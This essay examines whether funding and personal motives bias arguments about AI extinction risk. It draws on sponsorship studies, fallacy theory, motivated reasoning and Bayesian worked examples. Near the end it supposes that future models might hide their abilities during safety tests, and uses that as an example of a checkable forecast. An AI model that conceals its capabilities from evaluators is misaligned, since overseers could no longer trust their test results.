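The best-known measurements of how funding affects published conclusions come from drug trials. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies, and that the usual checks on a trial's quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsors can produce this effect without faking anything, for example by testing their drug against too low a dose of a rival or leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

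Lundh and colleagues compared the conclusions of sponsored and unsponsored drug studies, which they could do without knowing which drugs worked. A similar study of AI safety is therefore possible even though nobody can yet check who is right about extinction, but it would be harder. Drug trials address similar questions and report numerical results, whereas most safety papers don't estimate the overall risk. Medicine also has many studies that manufacturers didn't pay for. Most people who study existential risk full time rely on a few donors or work for an AI company, so there are few independent researchers to compare them with.

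Medical journals also expect authors to name their sponsors. When the academic Molly Crockett asked Ahmed whether AI safety had a similar culture of disclosure, Ahmed said it had "a hard opposite". She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. If authors follow such advice, a researcher who relies on their disclosures would count some funded work as unfunded, which would make any effect of funding look smaller than it is.

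Someone could still make a rough measurement like this:

1. Take a random sample of papers, reports and forum posts that argue for a higher or lower estimate of AI risk.
2. Ask readers who don't know the author or the funder to score each one.
3. Look up the authors' grants in the funders' public lists instead of relying on disclosure.
4. Compare each author's work before and after a first grant, and do the same for applicants who narrowly missed getting one.

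The last step is needed because donors may choose people who are already worried. Suppose 45 percent of the unfunded work argued for a higher risk and funding raised this by a third, as in drug research, to 60 percent. A simple comparison would need about 170 documents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could manage that much reading, but funders would have to let them see who had applied and been rejected.

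FTX's bankruptcy allows another comparison, because it ended grants for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. Ahmed said that some of the Future Fund's money went to computer science professors, who used it to buy a semester free from teaching and considered it an ordinary grant. Many of them probably weren't strongly committed to the cause beforehand. If they wrote more about catastrophe than similar professors while they had the money, and stopped when it ran out, selection of people who already worried about catastrophe would be an unlikely explanation.

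## What a motive can and cannot show about an argument

Even if a study found that the Future Fund's money had led those professors to write more about catastrophe, they might still have been right. A grant can tempt someone to exaggerate a danger, but it can also pay for the time needed to notice one. What a motive shows about the danger itself depends on whether the speaker gives reasons or asks others to take the claim on trust.

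### Arguments and testimony

Listeners can check an argument's reasons for themselves, but they have to take testimony on the speaker's word. Grace's example of the red cubes is an argument. Nobody needs to know who Grace is or who funds her to work out whether two people with different goals would compete for the same energy. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is testimony, because its weight depends on what he knows and how candid he is. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave no reasons and impressed people because of who had signed it, so it was fair to ask what the signatories stood to gain.

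A reply that attacks the speaker is called an "ad hominem" argument. Hitchcock writes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that introductory logic books typically treat such replies, including the charge that an opponent has a self-interested motive, as fallacies. But *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that someone who doubts a claim that rests only on the speaker's word is responding to a statement, not to an argument. Such a reply therefore leaves no argument unanswered.

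The founders of Mechanize run an AI company, so they have an obvious interest in rejecting calls to halt AI. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes few checkable predictions. Anyone can assess that complaint by reading the book, and its merit doesn't depend on who makes it.

Most arguments about superintelligence rest partly on testimony. Outsiders can judge whether developers who don't understand their models might lose control of them, but they have to rely largely on experts to know how little the developers understand. A speaker's motive may therefore be a reason to doubt the premise that depends on testimony and have no bearing on the others.

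### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false solely by where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gave the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters won't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as losing campaign donations over it wouldn't make it right. People who admire researchers for resigning over safety can wrongly conclude from the resignation alone that the researchers are right, but a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than of truth.

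A belief's origin can sometimes support it. If someone with good eyesight believes a cat is on a mat because they saw it in daylight from a few feet away, that is a good reason to accept the belief. It is much harder to use a belief's origin against it. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but some of the beliefs it produces are true, just as a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right about half the time. Klement argued that to infer that a belief is false, a critic would have to show that its source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. A teenager's habit of disagreeing with his parents about everything might be anti-reliable, if his parents are usually right. Nobody has shown that safety donors or AI companies make researchers wrong much more often than right.

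Motives are more useful against an argument that appeals to what people believe. Suppose a risk advocate says that many experts fear extinction, most likely because they have noticed a real danger. A critic can reply that grants, friendships and recruitment explain the fear equally well. If the critic is right, the argument fails, although the danger may still be real. If a sceptic says that many engineers who build AI are calm and that they would know, an advocate can point out that those engineers own company shares. A critic can make the same kind of reply to Alexander's appeal to the opinions of Hinton, Bengio and surveyed researchers, but not to Grace's red cubes.

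### When it is fair to bring up a motive

The philosopher Douglas Walton wrote several works on when it is reasonable to attack a speaker. In an example from Krabbe and Walton (1993), *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are greatly exaggerated and that dealing with it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton thought this was a valuable contribution, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her directorship. It doesn't refute her argument, but she now has to give more support for it, which she can do by, for example, citing an investigation by an independent agency.

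Wilma would also have been open to criticism if she had called acid rain a serious problem, because Bob could have asked why she was helping to cause it. AI executives are in the same position, since critics can say they are protecting sales if they call their technology safe, and can accuse them of advertising or hypocrisy if they call it dangerous. Krabbe and Walton proposed allowing the accusation without letting it end the discussion. A critic who would count anything Amodei said against him can't learn anything from what he says.

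They were much harsher about "poisoning the well", which means claiming that someone is so biased or dishonest that nothing they say can be trusted. They considered this always a fallacy in a discussion meant to settle a disagreement by reasoning. Andreessen's broad definition of a bootlegger came close to it, since a paid safety researcher could hardly say anything to escape the label.

*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells a child that smoking is unhealthy. The child answers, "You smoke yourself." Walton wrote that the child has a good point if he is questioning the parent's sincerity, but may be committing a fallacy if he rejects the health argument altogether. The parent could explain the inconsistency by saying that nicotine is addictive. Karpf challenged Amodei in much the same way over Anthropic's stock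 market listing. How dangerous AI is doesn't depend on whether Amodei's answer is convincing.

Walton also listed questions for testing attacks on a speaker's character or consistency. Three of them work equally well for accusations of bias:

1. How good is the evidence for the accusation?
2. Does the speaker's case depend on his or her credibility?
3. Is the critic concluding that the claim deserves less weight, or that it is false?

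Bass confused a grant with a salary when he said METR was on Anthropic's payroll, so his accusation does badly on the first question. But METR's credibility does matter, because METR often has access to models and systems that outsiders can't examine, and they have to take some of its findings on trust. At most, Bass could conclude that those findings deserve somewhat less weight until someone else has checked them.

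### How sincere people reach the conclusions they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments, the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished between wanting an accurate answer, whatever it is, and wanting a particular answer. People who want a particular answer still reason, but their wish influences which memories they search, which rules they apply and how they judge evidence. A student who hopes to succeed academically may remember her past successes better than her failures, and then form a theory about why her personality suits academic life. She feels objective because she doesn't realise that a different hope would have brought different memories to mind.

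Kunda argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and so believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". An intelligent researcher could use the evidence about superintelligence to make a respectable case for either a 1 percent risk or a 30 percent one, so there is plenty of room for wishes to influence the estimate. There is much less room for them to influence a dispute about whether AI can do advanced mathematics.

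If Kunda is right, a biased person's argument may have only true premises and still mislead, because its author never looked for opposing evidence. Every argument therefore relies a little on testimony, since readers have to trust that the author hasn't left out anything important. Knowing the author's interests helps them guess what might be missing. Readers of a safety group's list of alarming experiments should ask how often models behaved well in similar ones, and readers of an AI company's account of how well its safeguards work should ask about the failures.

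It is also hard to show that a wish caused a belief. Kunda reported that critics in the 1970s explained the results of all the experiments on motivated reasoning without mentioning motives. Someone may find a self-serving conclusion more plausible because of what they already believe. For example, a researcher who has built harmless neural networks for 20 years might expect the next one to be harmless too, even if he owned no shares and took no pride in his work. Kunda thought later experiments had made a good case for motives, but in those experiments psychologists could change what people wanted, and nobody can do that with LeCun or Yudkowsky.

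### Seeing bias in opponents and missing one's own

People often discount what their opponents say by calling them biased. Ballantyne (2015) called this practice debunking in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* and asked what would justify it. He rejected the argument that my opponent must be biased if I am right and they are as clever and well informed as I am, because it would let anyone dismiss every opponent. Yampolskiy's doubts about well-read sceptics lead toward the same argument.

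In a better case for debunking, a father at a school music contest insists that his child Aksel played best. We can discount his opinion because we know, without relying on our own view of the music, that parents tend to overrate their children. Even then, we should ask whether anything counteracts the bias. The father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. The same question applies to grantees. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute takes money from Coefficient Giving but has published very low estimates of extinction risk.

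Ballantyne's main worry was the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in other people much more readily than in oneself. We judge others by their behaviour but judge ourselves by introspection, which doesn't detect most biases. We also assume that we see the world as it is, so we conclude that a well-informed person who disagrees must have an ulterior motive. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq thought the American president was more self-interested than its supporters did. We overrate ourselves, too. In a 1977 study, 94 percent of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

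He compared the problem to flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's judgement, but her reasoning still seems good to her, so she needs an instrument to check whether she can trust it. The physiologist J. S. Haldane described an experiment in which two scientists sat in a low-pressure chamber until they were blue, shaking and barely able to stand. When colleagues let the air back in, the two wrote indignantly in their notes that "some bastard has turned tap".

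Nobody has a comparable instrument for bias. Psychologists recommend that people argue against their own first judgement, but doing so can convince them that they were right. Ballantyne allowed that some cases are easy to judge, such as climate researchers paid by the oil industry. He concluded that in harder cases we are entitled to dismiss our opponents less often than we would like, and should hold our controversial opinions less confidently. That advice applies equally to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 80 percent and someone who puts it at 0.1 percent.

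### What a warning is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a suspected bias should matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence is as dangerous as risk advocates believe, and then hears an expert warn about it. How much the warning should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the expert was to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. The probabilities of a warning in this table are illustrative assumptions.

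| Who warns | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest expert | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| An expert from a group in which half are honest and half would warn regardless | 92.5% | 62.5% | about 14% |
| An expert who would warn regardless | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| An expert who warns at heavy personal cost | 20% | 2% | about 53% |

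In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, and the honest expert warns in 90 of those. The expert also warns in 270 of the 900 where the danger isn't real, so 90 of the 360 warnings, or 25 percent, are correct. In the mixed group, the honest half warn at the same rates as before, and the other half warn 95 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real. On average, the group warns 92.5 percent of the time when the danger is real and 62.5 percent of the time when it isn't.

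If an expert would have given a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should leave a listener's estimate of the danger at 10 percent. A listener who trusted the expert, raised the estimate to 25 percent and then discovered the bias should go back to 10 percent but no lower, because this kind of bias only makes the warning uninformative. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger, which is what Klement meant by an anti-reliable source.

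The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Suppose experts who don't warn of the danger say all is well. The honest expert would then reassure people 10 percent of the time if the danger is real and 70 percent of the time if it isn't, so reassurance should lower the listener's estimate from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent. If half of the experts would reassure people 95 percent of the time regardless, perhaps because they own shares in AI companies, the estimate should fall only to about 7 percent. If all of them would do so, it should stay at 10 percent. Proof that every reassuring expert was protecting his shares would therefore not be evidence that AI is dangerous.

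An expert who gives up a lot to issue a warning changes the listener's estimate the most, because few people would do so without a strong reason. In the table, such warnings are rare in either case but ten times as likely if the danger is real. That ratio assumes that the expert is well informed as well as sincere, and people have given up careers and savings for prophecies that failed. If experts would make the same sacrifice just as often when the danger was imaginary, the sacrifice would prove their sincerity but leave the listener's estimate at 10 percent. How close the warnings from Kokotajlo and Coxon come to the tenfold ratio depends on how much they learned inside the companies that outsiders don't know.

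People who agree about all of this can still disagree about the danger if they started with different estimates. Someone who started at 1 percent would move only to about 3 percent after the honest warning and about 9 percent after the costly one. Two honest experts who reached their opinions independently would together raise the estimate from 10 percent to 50 percent. If the second had simply trusted the first, the second warning would add nothing.

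### Incentive stories that work in both directions

A common objection to incentive claims is that each side can use them against the other. Safety researchers can be accused of needing the danger to be real because donors pay them to study it, and AI developers of needing it to be unreal because investors pay them to build the technology. People could make the same accusations in debates about nuclear power or climate change. Critics can even use the same shareholding to explain both warnings and reassurance. Because these explanations fit any position, they don't help anyone work out who is biased.

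Pointing out that incentives run in both directions is a good objection to very general stories about bias, but opposite incentives may differ in strength and often affect different people. The incentives of a policy graduate on a fellowship do not cancel out those of an engineer with $5 million in shares. An accusation of bias becomes informative when it specifies who should be biased, in which direction and compared with whom, because it can then turn out to be wrong. For example, if company money made researchers complacent, we would expect a gap between industry and academia, but AI Impacts found none in the two groups' median estimates.

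A stronger reply is that people have to consider motives because they can't test the danger directly. Others can check an engineer's claim that a bridge will hold by putting weights on it, but nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so voters and legislators have to rely partly on what experts tell them. Krabbe and Walton thought questions about credibility were often legitimate when people lack hard evidence and depend on witnesses or authorities. A listener who ignores motives and treats every expert in the mixed group as honest will estimate 25 percent when the right answer is 14.

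I think this reply succeeds, but it makes Ballantyne's problem worse. Without direct tests of the danger, people need to judge motives more and have fewer ways to discover that they have misjudged them. They can reduce the problem by relying more on arguments they can check, and experts can help by working in ways that require less trust.

### Ways to need less trust

Disclosure is the simplest of these. If experts published their grants, shareholdings and plans to change jobs, listeners would know better which row of the table to use. They would still have to guess the probabilities, and disclosure forms don't cover friendships or the embarrassment of admitting a mistake.

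Disclosing evidence helps readers more than disclosing interests, because it lets them check a claim they would otherwise have to take on trust. Navaie has proposed a code of eight principles for safety research, including a four-level "disclosure ladder" for results that researchers can't publish in full because they contain dangerous information or commercial secrets. Such a scheme might have helped with the secretive AI organisation that Taylor described. Only one of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study met the standard for transparency. Researchers who adopt strict rules before their rivals may be at a disadvantage, so journals and funders would probably have to require them of everyone.

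People also reason more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Members of an expert panel on AI risk should therefore know from the start that critics will question them. Expecting to explain oneself can also do harm, however. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions let irrelevant information influence them more.

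In an adversarial collaboration, each side's arguments are examined by people who disagree with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's attempt in 2023 barely changed the participants' estimates, but outsiders can benefit even if nobody changes their mind. If a risk advocate and a sceptic both sign the same description of the evidence, neither one's motives can easily explain its content. They can also identify the exact premise they disagree on, so that others know where to look for new evidence.

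Ballantyne suggested borrowing the practice of recusal, in which college deans and journal editors step aside from decisions where they may be biased. He was unsure how it would work in intellectual disputes. Because of the blind spot, biased people are bad at noticing when they should step aside, so someone else would have to set the rules. In AI, strict rules might also exclude most of the people who understand the newest systems.

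Predictions require the least trust, because anyone can compare them with what happens. Suppose an advocate gives a 60 percent chance that the next generation of models will hide their abilities during safety tests, and a sceptic gives 10 percent. If investigators find that the models do, a listener who had considered the two equally credible should favour the advocate's view by six to one. If a thorough search finds that they don't, the listener should favour the sceptic's by a little over two to one (90 percent against 40). The listener can work this out without knowing who paid either of them. But the prediction has to follow from the person's view of the danger, and a forecast about mathematics competitions does not.
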